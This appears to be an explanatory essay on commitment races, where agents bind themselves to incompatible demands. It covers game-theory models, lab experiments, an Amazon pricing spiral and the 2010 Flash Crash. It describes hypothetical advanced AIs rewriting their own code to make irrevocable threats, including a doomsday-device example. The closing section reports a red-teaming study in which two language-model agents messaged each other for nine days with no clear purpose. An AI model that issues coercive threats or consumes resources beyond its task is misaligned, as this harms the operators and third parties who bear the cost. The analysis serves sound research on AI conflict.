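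Dutta objects to the assumption that a commitment is equally likely to hold whatever its maker demands. Suppose two negotiators are dividing 100 units, and the cost of backing down is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. If one demands 60, leaving 40, the other gains by giving way only if its cost is below 40. If the demand is 90, that cost must be below 10. A larger demand therefore makes the opponent more likely to stand firm.

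This can be enough to prevent an impasse. In Dutta's model, the negotiators learn both costs, with a very small error, before deciding whether to back down. They always reach agreement if they face the same uncertain cost. They also do so if their costs are independent and high costs are at least as likely as in the example above.

Dutta's real-life example is a dispute in India in 2011, when the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill. Neither could be sure how the public would react. Hazare's movement attracted huge support, which meant that he had more to lose by retreating and the government had less. Everyone could see this from rallies and opinion polls, and the government backed down.

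A program that cannot lower its demand doesn't fit this more hopeful model. Its cost of backing down is effectively infinite, whether it has demanded 51 units or 99. That is close to Crawford's assumption that the cost is either very low or prohibitive, under which Dutta finds that disagreement remains possible even when both sides can see the costs. A commitment backed by a deposit is closer to the hopeful case, because an agent can choose to forfeit the deposit. Agents that can bind themselves absolutely are therefore at greater risk of colliding than agents that can only make breaking their word expensive.

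The effect of a collision also depends on how long the commitments last. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let commitments lapse at random and let negotiators make new ones. The two sides still begin with incompatible offers, but they reach agreement once one side's commitment lapses, so the collision delays agreement instead of preventing it. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the eventual terms.

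Adding parties doesn't remove the problem. In *Commitment and conflict in multilateral bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg analyze bargaining in groups whose members can try to commit before each round of talks. If everyone must agree to a deal, at least one equilibrium always wastes some of the gains, and every equilibrium does so if commitment attempts are likely enough to fail.

### What "at the same time" means

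In these models the negotiators commit at the same moment, but commitments made years apart can also collide. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) says that commitments are made "at the same time" when each side commits without knowing about the other's commitment. If one company fixes its agent's demands in January and another does so in June without knowing about the first, the two commitments are simultaneous in this sense.

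Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, describes agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also usually give in to a credible threat, because resisting would only make things worse from that point on. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control the other, which creates a commitment race.

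The race to commit first discourages agents from learning about each other. An agent that discovers an opponent's commitment before making its own will have to yield to it, so it gains by committing while it still knows little. Committing early also leaves it less time to consider what a sensible commitment would be. Kokotajlo writes that agents would be better off as a group if they learned more before committing, but each benefits from going early. The race therefore produces hidden commitments even if neither side tries to conceal anything.

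A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two AIs competing for a resource. Each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60 per cent of it. Neither can verify the other's commitment until some time after it is made, so both may lock in their demands, which would total 120 per cent of the resource.

The verification lag is the time between one agent making a commitment and the other being able to see it. Suppose each of two agents commits at a random moment in a fixed window, and holds back only if it has already seen the other's commitment. They collide if the two moments are closer together than the lag. If the lag is a tenth of the window, the chance that the moments are far enough apart is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the chance of a collision is 19 per cent. In general, if the lag is a share *L* of the window,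 the chance of a collision is 1 − (1 − *L*)².

| Lag as a share of the window | Chance of collision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 25% | 44% |
| 50% | 75% |

For two agents and a short lag, the risk of a collision is about twice the lag's share of the window. The risk rises with the number of agents, because any of the others might commit before the first commitment becomes visible. With ten agents and a lag of a tenth of the window, the chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent.

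The illustration optimistically assumes that agents don't hurry. If two agents race to be first and both commit within the first fifth of the window, a verification lag of a tenth of the original window equals half the time they use. The risk of collision rises from 19 to 75 per cent, even though verification is as fast as before. Enabling agents to bind themselves faster has the same effect unless verification speeds up too.

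AIs could try to avoid a collision by adding an escape clause, so that each demands 60 per cent unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would always work. An AI might keep its demand unconditional because it expects the other to exploit the clause by demanding a lot and waiting for it to withdraw. Suppose two AIs with the clause would both withdraw and settle for 50 per cent each, an AI without the clause would get 60 per cent against one that has it, and two AIs without it would fight. Deciding whether to include the clause is then another game of Chicken.

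### When both sides think they are being fair

People in laboratory games collide much less often than these models predict. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargained over 12 euros in each of 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. Of these students, 96 played a version in which both players could simultaneously bind themselves to accept no less than an amount they chose. One player, the proposer, then made a final offer. If they failed to agree, the proposer received 2 euros and the responder nothing.

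Both players usually committed to about half the money, although a purely selfish responder would have held out for 10 euros and the proposer would have gained nothing by committing. By the last rounds, almost all commitments were for 5 or 6 euros, and incompatible ones had nearly disappeared. Players reached agreement more often than in a take-it-or-leave-it game without commitments.

An obvious rule of fairness probably helped players agree, since each could guess what the other would consider reasonable. Practice also helped, with the chance of agreement rising by about two percentage points per round, but an AI agent that makes a single irrevocable commitment has no practice rounds.

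People do worse when more than one rule is plausible. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, reviews experiments from the late 1970s and early 1980s by Alvin Roth and colleagues, in which pairs of people divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning a personal prize, typically $5 for one player and $20 for the other. One fair division gives each player 50 tickets. Another gives 80 tickets to the player with the $5 prize and 20 to the player with the $20 prize, so that each player's expected winnings are $4.

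When players knew only their own prize, almost all pairs split the tickets equally. When they knew both prizes, agreements averaged about halfway between the two rules and varied much more. Across the experiments, between 8 and 33 per cent of pairs failed to agree before the deadline and got nothing. Failures were most common when both players knew enough to apply more than one rule, or when they were unsure what the other knew. Unlike agents that have already bound themselves, these players could exchange messages and change their proposals until the deadline.

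Kokotajlo imagines the same problem between two advanced AIs. Each thinks about commitment races and then modifies itself to resist and punish bullying, but they define bullying differently. For one, it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each treats the other's position as an attack.

Kokotajlo gives no figures, but a simple example shows how the two rules can lead to different results. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units of computing time, and the second can use at most 50. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

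- The Nash solution chooses the division that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. Here that is 50 units each, since 50 × 50 = 2,500 is the largest product available.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could possibly receive. The first agent could receive 100 units and the second 50, so the first should get twice as much as the second. That gives them about 67 and 33.

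The first agent does better under Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second under Nash. If each has bound itself to the rule that favours it, they demand 67 + 50 = 117 units when only 100 are available, even though neither asks for more than a well-known theory of fair bargaining would give it. If both had adopted the same rule, their demands would have totalled 100. If each had chosen the rule that favours the other, they would have claimed only 83.

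A modest demand therefore does not guarantee safety. In another of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, one agent has committed to demanding 50 per cent in all circumstances. The other has committed to demanding 80 per cent and to setting off a doomsday device if it gets less. The device goes off partly because the first agent won't accept less than half.

### Would capable agents avoid the race?

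The most common objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee such disasters and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that an agent has to balance the value of further thought against the advantage of going early, so the race pushes it to commit sooner than it otherwise would. It makes the commitment with what it understands at the time, however wise it later becomes. In the Ellingsen–Miettinen model, negotiators understand the situation perfectly and still collide, which is a further reason to doubt the objection.

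Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats, so AIs may not either. Kokotajlo answers that people are bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI could do it by changing its own code. An AI might also be harder to retaliate against, and might not worry about its reputation if it didn't expect to meet other powerful agents. People do sometimes make serious threats and fight, particularly where there is no authority to stop them. This reply is strongest for isolated encounters between very powerful systems. Commercial agents whose operators deal with each other every week have more to lose from a reputation for refusing to compromise.

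*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 online post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that the time pressure is imaginary. The post mainly concerns agents so far apart that they can learn about each other only through simulation. It argues that such an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before looking at the other side's commitment, because it can't be bullied by a threat it hasn't seen.

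Since both sides would be committing in ignorance, their demands could overlap, so the post adds a rule to limit the damage. Suppose each side demands 51 per cent of a pie and leaves 49 for the other. Each side destroys anything the other takes above 49, plus half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51. Each side's final share, *x*, is then 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*), which gives 47. The collision destroys 6 per cent of the pie instead of all of it.

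The further punishment is needed because, under a simple cap, an agent could demand 70 per cent in the hope of meeting one that had asked for only 30, and it would lose nothing if it guessed wrong.

The rule works well for small overlaps, but losses grow quickly as the overlap increases. If each side demands 60 per cent and leaves the other 40, the same arithmetic gives each only 20. In the computing-time example, the first agent would end up with about 33 units and the second with about 17, so half of the total would be lost. According to the post, larger overlaps would destroy more, but superintelligent agents should be able to predict each other's demands well enough to avoid them. The clash between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules is a reason to doubt that, because an agent can know both rules without knowing which one the other has chosen.

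The author soon became less confident, and on 13 April put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent. An agent might not be able to think carefully about its commitment without also working out what the other side would do, which would again expose it to the other side's threats.

Three days later the author described a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose an agent refuses every unfair ultimatum, except that it yields to an opponent that bound itself without knowing about this exception. Yielding appears harmless, because it avoids a pointless fight and can't have encouraged an opponent that didn't know about the exception. But if capable agents generally reason like this, an agent that binds itself early, while still ignorant of the exception, wins, so agents again have a reason to race to commit first.

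A commenter suggested refusing the ultimatum to punish the earlier decision to issue it. If agents expect refusals, fewer will bind themselves to unfair demands. The author thought this might be a better argument than the original one, but it works only if the agents making early commitments can anticipate how a more sophisticated opponent will respond. The revised post claims only that its punishment rule could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

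Kokotajlo has since become somewhat more optimistic but still treats the problem as a priority. A later online comment by Kokotajlo suggested that an agent could refuse any action it recognises as giving in to exploitation. It could also avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do until it has found a good bargaining strategy. If many agents had defences like these, aggressive commitments would mostly lead to damaging fights and would stop being attractive. Kokotajlo expects AIs to handle such situations better than people do, but concedes that AIs that defer to people would handle them only about as well as those people.

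Anthony DiGiovanni, who researches bargaining between AIs, doubts that these defences are reliable. A refusal to be exploited deters opponents who adapt to it, but some opponents may already have committed themselves. They may have reasoned that any willingness to compromise would weaken their bargaining position, the same reasoning that led the first agent to adopt its defences. Kokotajlo accepted that a firm agent could still suffer in such a conflict, even though nobody would gain from harming it.

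Despite their disagreement, both would leave the choice of a detailed bargaining strategy to later, more capable systems. Before that, DiGiovanni would also set up safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects capable AIs to use such methods by default but doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on.

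DiGiovanni also argues that being good at other problems doesn't make an agent good at this one, and that people may cause the damage before capable systems can influence the decision. For example, a developer might fix an early system's demands without considering what other developers have done. A more intelligent successor would then inherit a commitment that it would never have chosen and might be unable to undo.

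## What happens when a commitment is seen poorly or not at all

Agents often have a partial or unreliable view of each other's commitments. An agent may receive a report that is occasionally wrong, have to spend resources to inspect its counterpart's instructions, or have only past behaviour to judge by. In theory, even a tiny chance of error can eliminate a commitment's influence, yet the commitment can keep its full influence when the other agent sees it only some of the time, provided that what it sees is accurate. Influence therefore does not necessarily fade gradually as the view gets worse.

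### How a small error can remove all influence

Models of commitment usually assume that one party moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens when only the first assumption holds. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, reproduces Bagwell's example and solves it by computer. In the example, a leader chooses S or C, and then a follower chooses between the same two actions. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

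| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader chooses C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower always wants to match the leader. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader gets 5 from S and 4 from C, so the leader chooses S. If the follower sees nothing, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does. The leader gets 6 instead of 5 if the follower chooses S, and 4 instead of 3 if the follower chooses C. The follower expects this and also chooses C, so the leader gets 4.

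Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is right 99 per cent of the time. The leader might hope to settle on S and still get about 5, but this plan fails:

1. If the follower is sure that the leader has chosen S, it will treat a report of C as one of the rare errors.
2. It therefore answers with S whatever the report says.
3. The leader can now switch to C and collect about 6, so the follower was wrong to be sure of S.

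If the follower is certain of C instead, it treats a report of S as an error and always answers with C. The leader's best choice is then C, so the follower's belief is correct. This is the only equilibrium in which neither side randomises, and it gives the leader a payoff of 4, the same as if the follower had seen nothing. Raising the accuracy of the reports to 99.9 per cent doesn't change this result, because a report can't alter a belief held with certainty.

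The follower gets 4 when it sees the leader's commitment poorly, but only 2 when it sees S clearly and responds to it. It therefore has no reason to want more accurate reports, much as an agent in a commitment race prefers not to learn what its opponent has done.

In Chicken, by contrast, Emil can still win when Nora has only a noisy view of his move, but his victory is no longer guaranteed. Bagwell showed that when the follower has a single best reply to each move, noise leaves the same unrandomised equilibria as when both sides move at once. In Chicken, these include one where Emil goes straight and Nora swerves, and another where Nora goes straight whatever she hears about Emil.

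### How doubt restores the advantage

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which the players randomise. When observation errors are rare, one of these equilibria gives the leader almost as much as perfect observation would.

Suppose 10 per cent of reports are wrong and the leader chooses S 90 per cent of the time. A report of C is then equally likely to be a true report of C (0.1 × 0.9) or a false report of S (0.9 × 0.1), so the follower does equally well answering it with S or C. If the follower answers a report of C with S 37.5 per cent of the time, and always answers a report of S with S, the leader does equally well from both choices and is willing to randomise. The leader's average payoff is then about 4.88. For an error rate *e* of up to a quarter, the average is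 5 − *e*/(1 − 2*e*), or 4.99 when 1 per cent of reports are wrong. Turocy's calculations confirm that this equilibrium exists as long as reports are right at least three-quarters of the time.

There is also an equilibrium in which both sides choose C, and a third in which the leader occasionally chooses S. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the equilibrium most favourable to the leader. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found that in most games, whatever the number of players, at least one of the sensible outcomes under perfect observation can still be closely approximated in equilibrium when observation is slightly noisy. Neither result explains how two strangers would come to randomise in exactly the right proportions.

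Doubt can also arise because the leader knows something about itself that the follower doesn't. Giovanni Maggi studied this case in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (1999). To see why this kind of doubt helps, suppose that 20 per cent of leaders can't choose S, and the follower can't tell which. If all the others choose S and 10 per cent of reports are wrong, a report of C is true 69 per cent of the time, so the follower believes it. A leader that can choose S then averages 4.8 from S and 4.2 from C, so it chooses S and doesn't need to randomise. Real encounters between agents probably resemble this case more than Bagwell's, because an agent rarely knows exactly what its counterpart's operator wants.

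The type of error also matters. Consider two firms that choose how much to produce, where the profit on each unit is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If one moves first in full view, it produces 6, the other responds with 3, and they earn 18 and 9. But if the second firm observes the first firm's output with a slight error, the first has an incentive to produce a little less than 6, because cutting output to 5.9 raises its profit to 18.29 if the second firm stays at 3. Maggi showed that this incentive leads back to 4 units each if neither firm randomises.

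Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026) proved a result more favourable to the first firm in markets of this kind, in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*. If errors can never exceed a small enough limit, the first firm keeps nearly all of its advantage in every sequential equilibrium (one in which players also respond sensibly to unexpected events). For example, if errors never exceed 0.1, a follower that expected 4 units but reads 6 can't attribute the difference to measurement error. In Bagwell's example, either report can follow either choice, so the follower can always attribute an unexpected report to error. An operator that wants others to respond to its agent's commitment may therefore gain more from ruling out large errors than from making errors rarer.

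### When looking has a price

Sometimes the follower can see a commitment perfectly, but only by giving something up, such as the time it takes to read a long contract. A follower that is sure what it would find won't give up even a tiny amount to look. The leader knows this and, in Bagwell's example, chooses C.

Randomising can again restore the leader's full advantage from commitment. If looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.05, the leader can choose C one time in twenty, so that the expected gain from looking exactly offsets that loss. The follower looks half the time and otherwise assumes S. The leader then gets 5 from choosing S and an average of 5 from choosing C, which yields 4 or 6 with equal probability.

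A first mover can't always protect its advantage by randomising. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, analysed pressure groups that spend money to win a favourable political decision. The group that moves first always has one best level of spending, so it never wants to randomise. The second group can work out that level and never pays to check it, so the advantage of moving first disappears, however small the cost of checking. The commitment keeps its full value if the second player can instead pay a small cost to see the outcome of the first player's effort, such as the distance a rival long jumper has reached. Luck makes that outcome unpredictable, so seeing it is worth the cost.

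*The Fragility of Commitment* finds the same loss of influence in standard models of firms competing on output or price. It also finds that commitment regains its value when the players are not fully rational.

### What people do in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics students in Berlin, using payoffs in German marks with the same structure as Bagwell's. Each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the opposite one on the outside. The follower had to respond before opening the envelope. Students kept the same role for five rounds and never met the same partner twice. The group with perfect information used an ordinary decision sheet instead.

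The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each group chose S.

| Accuracy of the report | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 14 |
| 99% | 13 | 19 |
| 90% | 7 | 14 |

In a further ten-round session with 90 per cent accuracy, the number of leaders choosing S rose from 3 to 9 out of 11. Across the noisy sessions, followers who received a report of S answered with C in only 16 of 212 cases. They treated the report as the choice itself, and leaders learned that they could rely on this. Huck and Müller suspect that leaders with perfect information chose S less consistently because they got bored.

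The results contradict Bagwell's prediction for experienced players, but not for beginners. With 10 per cent errors, most leaders started by choosing C, as Bagwell's argument implies, and changed only after several rounds of learning how followers responded. An agent that makes one irrevocable commitment to a stranger is in the same position as these beginners.

Experience doesn't always favour the leader either. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) analysed several learning processes in a similar game. Most could settle on the outcome where both sides choose C, and some always did. In one class of processes, where players adopt more successful strategies and occasionally experiment at random, this was the only long-run outcome once the population was large enough (more than 100 players with 1 per cent errors). Agents could therefore learn by trial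 and error to ignore accurate reports of each other's commitments, even though the students did not.

### Secret instructions to a representative

An operator who instructs an agent is in much the same position as owners who set a manager's pay. In *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011) study firms that choose their output one after another, after the owners have publicly announced how they will reward their managers. In the earlier two-firm market, the second firm's owners do best by rewarding their manager as if each unit sold earned an extra 4. The first firm knows that this manager will produce a lot, so it cuts its own output. The table compares this public bonus with no bonus and with a secret bonus that the first firm doesn't expect. Profits exclude managers' pay.

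| Second firm's contract | First firm's output | Second firm's output | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Public bonus | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Secret bonus | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

A public bonus raises the second firm's profit from 9 to 12, but a secret one lowers it to 5. The manager produces more in both cases, but the first firm produces less only if it knows about the bonus. Secrecy also hurts the first firm, which would have earned 8 if it had known about the bonus.

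Owners who know their contract will stay secret do best to offer no bonus, and a rival that understands this will expect none. According to Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, the economist Michael Katz showed in 1991 that delegation has no strategic value if rivals can't observe the contract. They add that Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai found in 1997 that delegation can have value if rivals have some chance of observing the contract accurately.

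With Bagwell's payoffs, a leader can benefit from a commitment that the follower sees accurately only some of the time. Suppose the leader gives a representative fixed instructions, which the follower sometimes reads and otherwise knows nothing about. If the follower reads them, the leader gets 5 by ordering S and 4 by ordering C. If the follower doesn't read them, the leader gets 1 less by ordering S than by ordering C, whatever the follower assumes. The leader therefore orders S whenever the follower is more likely than not to read the instructions. The follower can work this out, so it chooses S even when it hasn't read them, and the leader gets 5 every time.

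A commitment secures its full advantage if the follower sees the agent's real instructions 51 per cent of the time, because a follower that has read them can't dismiss them as an error. A report of the instructions that is right 99 per cent of the time may secure none of that advantage, because the follower can treat it as mistaken. An operator might therefore achieve as much by allowing frequent spot checks as by publishing everything, provided it can prove that the agent follows the instructions that inspectors see.

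Secret instructions can also change the outcome when no one inspects them, if counterparts know how common such instructions are. In the purchasing example, the supplier's agent raises its offer to every buyer from $30,000 to $50,000 once more than 40 per cent of buyers' agents have orders to insist on $50,000. Until then, a buyer who secretly gives such an order loses nothing, because it can get $30,000 elsewhere, and the supplier bears the whole cost of the failed sale.

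The secret bonus made the manager produce too much and lost the owners money, so they had a reason to drop it. The secret minimum costs the buyer nothing as long as the other supplier is available, so the buyer can keep it even though it wastes the gains from trade. Operators should therefore ask what a private instruction will cost them if nobody adapts to it.

### Inferring a commitment from past behaviour

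A party that can't read its counterpart's instructions may try to infer them from the counterpart's past actions. Katz doubted that this would reveal much about managers' contracts. Many countries require listed companies to disclose their managers' pay, but as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos note, the disclosures give the amounts and not the rule that produced them. An agent's record of past deals similarly shows what it agreed to but not the instructions it was following.

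*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) examines commitments to act in a certain way with a fixed probability. The payoffs in one of its examples would fit a shopping site whose agent shows the site's own products first with probability *p* in each search. If a supplier believes that *p* is at most one half, it tolerates this and the site gains *p*. Otherwise, the supplier retaliates and the site loses *p*.

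If the supplier knew *p* exactly, the site would do best by choosing one half, for a payoff of 0.5. But suppose the supplier can only count how often the site's products came first in a sample of past searches. With an odd number of searches, the observed share is above one half exactly half the time, so the site gains 0.5 half the time and loses 0.5 the other half, for an average of zero. A sample of 1,001 searches is no better than one of 11, because the errors get smaller but half of them still fall on the wrong side of one half.

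The site can solve this by choosing a lower *p*. If it sets *p* at 0.4, a supplier that sees 25 searches wrongly retaliates about 15 per cent of the time, and the site averages about 0.28. With a longer record, the site can safely set *p* closer to one half. Muthukumar and Sahai show how to calculate such a safety margin in more complicated games, and prove that the leader's payoff approaches the ideal as observations accumulate. In their simulations, a defender protected five targets against an attacker who had watched its past choices. The commitment that is best under perfect observation did much worse on average than one with a margin, even after a very large number of observations.

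This loss occurs when a commitment involves randomising and a slight misreading would trigger a response that is much worse for the leader. A commitment to do the same thing every time is safe, because every observation shows the same action. The leader is also safe in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The follower is already choosing the response that hurts the leader most, so a misreading can only help the leader. The agents most at risk are those that operators have tuned to take exactly as much as others will tolerate.

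In Muthukumar and Sahai's model, the follower believes that the leader has a fixed commitment and takes the record at face value. Unlike the follower in Bagwell's argument, it responds to what it sees, but the leader can still lose everything it hoped to gain. Muthukumar and Sahai also prove that the most an agent can gain from being misread shrinks as the record grows.

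## How fixed automatic rules drive each other upward

Many automated systems apply a fixed rule, such as pricing a product slightly below a rival's, without using the rival's record to predict what it will do. Their operators may not know that the rival's price is also set by a program that reacts to theirs. Each response then causes the next, and prices, sales or retaliation can reach levels that neither operator would have approved.

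A fixed automatic rule acts as a commitment only until someone intervenes, so the damage depends on how fast the loop runs and how soon someone notices.

### Two booksellers on Amazon

In April 2011 a researcher in a biology laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen, the head of the laboratory, tracked the prices and worked out the cause.

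Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At that rate, a $100 book passes $1 million in the 39th round.

The prices Eisen recorded fit these multipliers closely. Applying them in turn to $1,730,045.91 gives $3,536,674 at the fifth price change, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds lead to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

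Each rule made sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to offer the lowest price. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and counted on its good customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would have had to buy the book from profnath to fill the order, so it needed a margin. Neither program had an upper limit on the price.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, still 1.27059 times as much. Profnath's correction had ended the spiral, while bordeebook's rule apparently stayed the same. If the two prices had started near that level and gone up once a day, they had been climbing for about seven weeks. Neither rule was well hidden, since Eisen deduced both from public listings, but the sellers weren't watching those listings.

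### When a loop settles down

If one seller always charges *a* times the other's price, and the other charges *b* times the first's, every round multiplies both prices by *ab*. Prices grow without limit if *ab* is above one, stay the same if it equals one, and shrink if it is below one. Because profnath charged 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, any markup by bordeebook above 0.17 per cent would make both prices grow without limit, and its markup was 27 per cent.

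Rules that only multiply the other seller's price would push a shrinking price toward zero, so practical ones usually add a fixed amount to cover costs. If the first seller charges $10 plus half the second's price, and the second charges $10 plus 80 per cent of the first's, the prices settle at $25 and $30. If a typing error then puts the first seller's price at $100, its next three prices are $55, $37 and $29.80. Each round, the distance from $25 shrinks to 0.4 times its previous size, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In general, if the multipliers are *a* and *b*, a disturbance is (*ab*)ⁿ times its original size after *n* rounds, so it dies out whenever *ab* is below one.

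An operator can't check this condition by examining only its own rule. The program profnath used always undercut its rival, but it pushed prices up because of a multiplier that profnath had not chosen. The same problem arises with automated defence systems. If one side's system answers each attack with one 1.5 times as large and the other side's uses a multiplier of 0.6, the attacks shrink by a tenth each round. If the other side's system also uses 1.5, the attacks are about 58 times their original size after five rounds.

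A limit on one side is enough to stop the growth, even if the other side's rule stays secret. If profnath's program had capped its price at $200, bordeebook's copy would never have cost more than about $254.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Each round of the booksellers' loop took a day, but programs in electronic markets react to each other within fractions of a second. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report that September, the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC, which oversees the stock market, found that over 20,000 trades had taken place at prices more than 60 per cent away from those of moments before, some at a penny and others at $100,000.

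The report traced the collapse to an automatic selling program. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor, which the press identified as the fund company Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it completed the sale in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the same investor had combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

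The economist Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, identifies the feedback loop central to the report's account. The first buyers were largely high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within moments and rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, mostly without adding to their holdings. Those trades raised the volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster, although few new buyers wanted to keep what it sold.

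The stability condition applies here too. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts changing hands in that minute, counting the sale itself and any resales. The program then sells another 0.09*k* contracts in the next minute as a result. If *k* is above about 11, its sales keep accelerating. If *k* is 5, they level off at 1.8 times what they would be if the program ignored the trading it had caused.

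Other traders could not see this rule. The exchange showed them the size and price of waiting orders but no names, so they couldn't tell that one program had tens of thousands of contracts left to sell and would sell them at any price. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) covers every E-mini account that traded that day and on the three days before. The journal version reports that the combined holdings of the traders who normally pass contracts between buyers and sellers never exceeded 6,000. The program was bound to sell 75,000 contracts, more than ten times what those traders would hold.

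By 2:45:28 buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning, and the price had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold most of the rest during the recovery. Its rule could do much less harm once buyers had returned.

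### What later research disputed

The size and timing of the sale and the rule behind it are well established, but it is less certain that they were enough to cause the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the complete order book, the list of all waiting orders, millisecond by millisecond. They concluded that the official explanation fits the data, and built a simulation in which a large sale in an unsettled market produces a similar collapse.

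The sale nevertheless looks too small to explain the fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, put it at 1.49 per cent of an average day's trading. Their model of how large sales move prices predicts a fall of 0.61 per cent, about an eighth of the actual fall. They suggest that the unusual speed of the selling may explain the difference. If so, the fact that the program sold without regard to time mattered more than the number of contracts it sold.

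Researchers also disagree about how the program sold. The data company Nanex argued that the program never sold at the prices buyers were already bidding but waited for buyers to accept its own offers, which would make it hard to blame for pushing the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen, who obtained the seller's records, found that half of its orders were to sell immediately at whatever price was available. Their paper *The Flash Crash* argues that a further cause may have been a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line.

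Kirilenko and colleagues changed their account of high-frequency traders' role between versions of their study. In 2014 they wrote that these traders had not caused the crash but had made it worse by selling ahead of slower participants. In the journal version, they emphasise that the traders' usual pattern did not change as prices fell. These findings are compatible because a program can do more harm in a falling market without changing how it trades.

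In 2015 the US government named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had used a program to place large sell orders he meant to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao admitted that these orders contributed to an extreme imbalance on the day of the crash. The orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all waiting sell orders. But he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about two minutes before the steepest fall. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices, and they consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash.

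Aldrich and colleagues also found that trade reports for a fund tracking the same index arrived increasingly late during the fall. The recovery began just after the delay reached 90 seconds and the system started labeling these trades as late. Traders may have pulled out because they no longer trusted the prices, or the rush of trading may have caused the delays. The five-second pause came at almost the same moment, so it is hard to know how much the pause contributed to the recovery.

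### A loop between AI agents

Language-model agents can also trigger each other's responses. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave agents their own computers, email and accounts on the chat service Discord, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. In one case, two agents began a conversation with no human involved. SoylentNews quotes the finding that they exchanged messages for at least nine days, using computing resources for no clear purpose.

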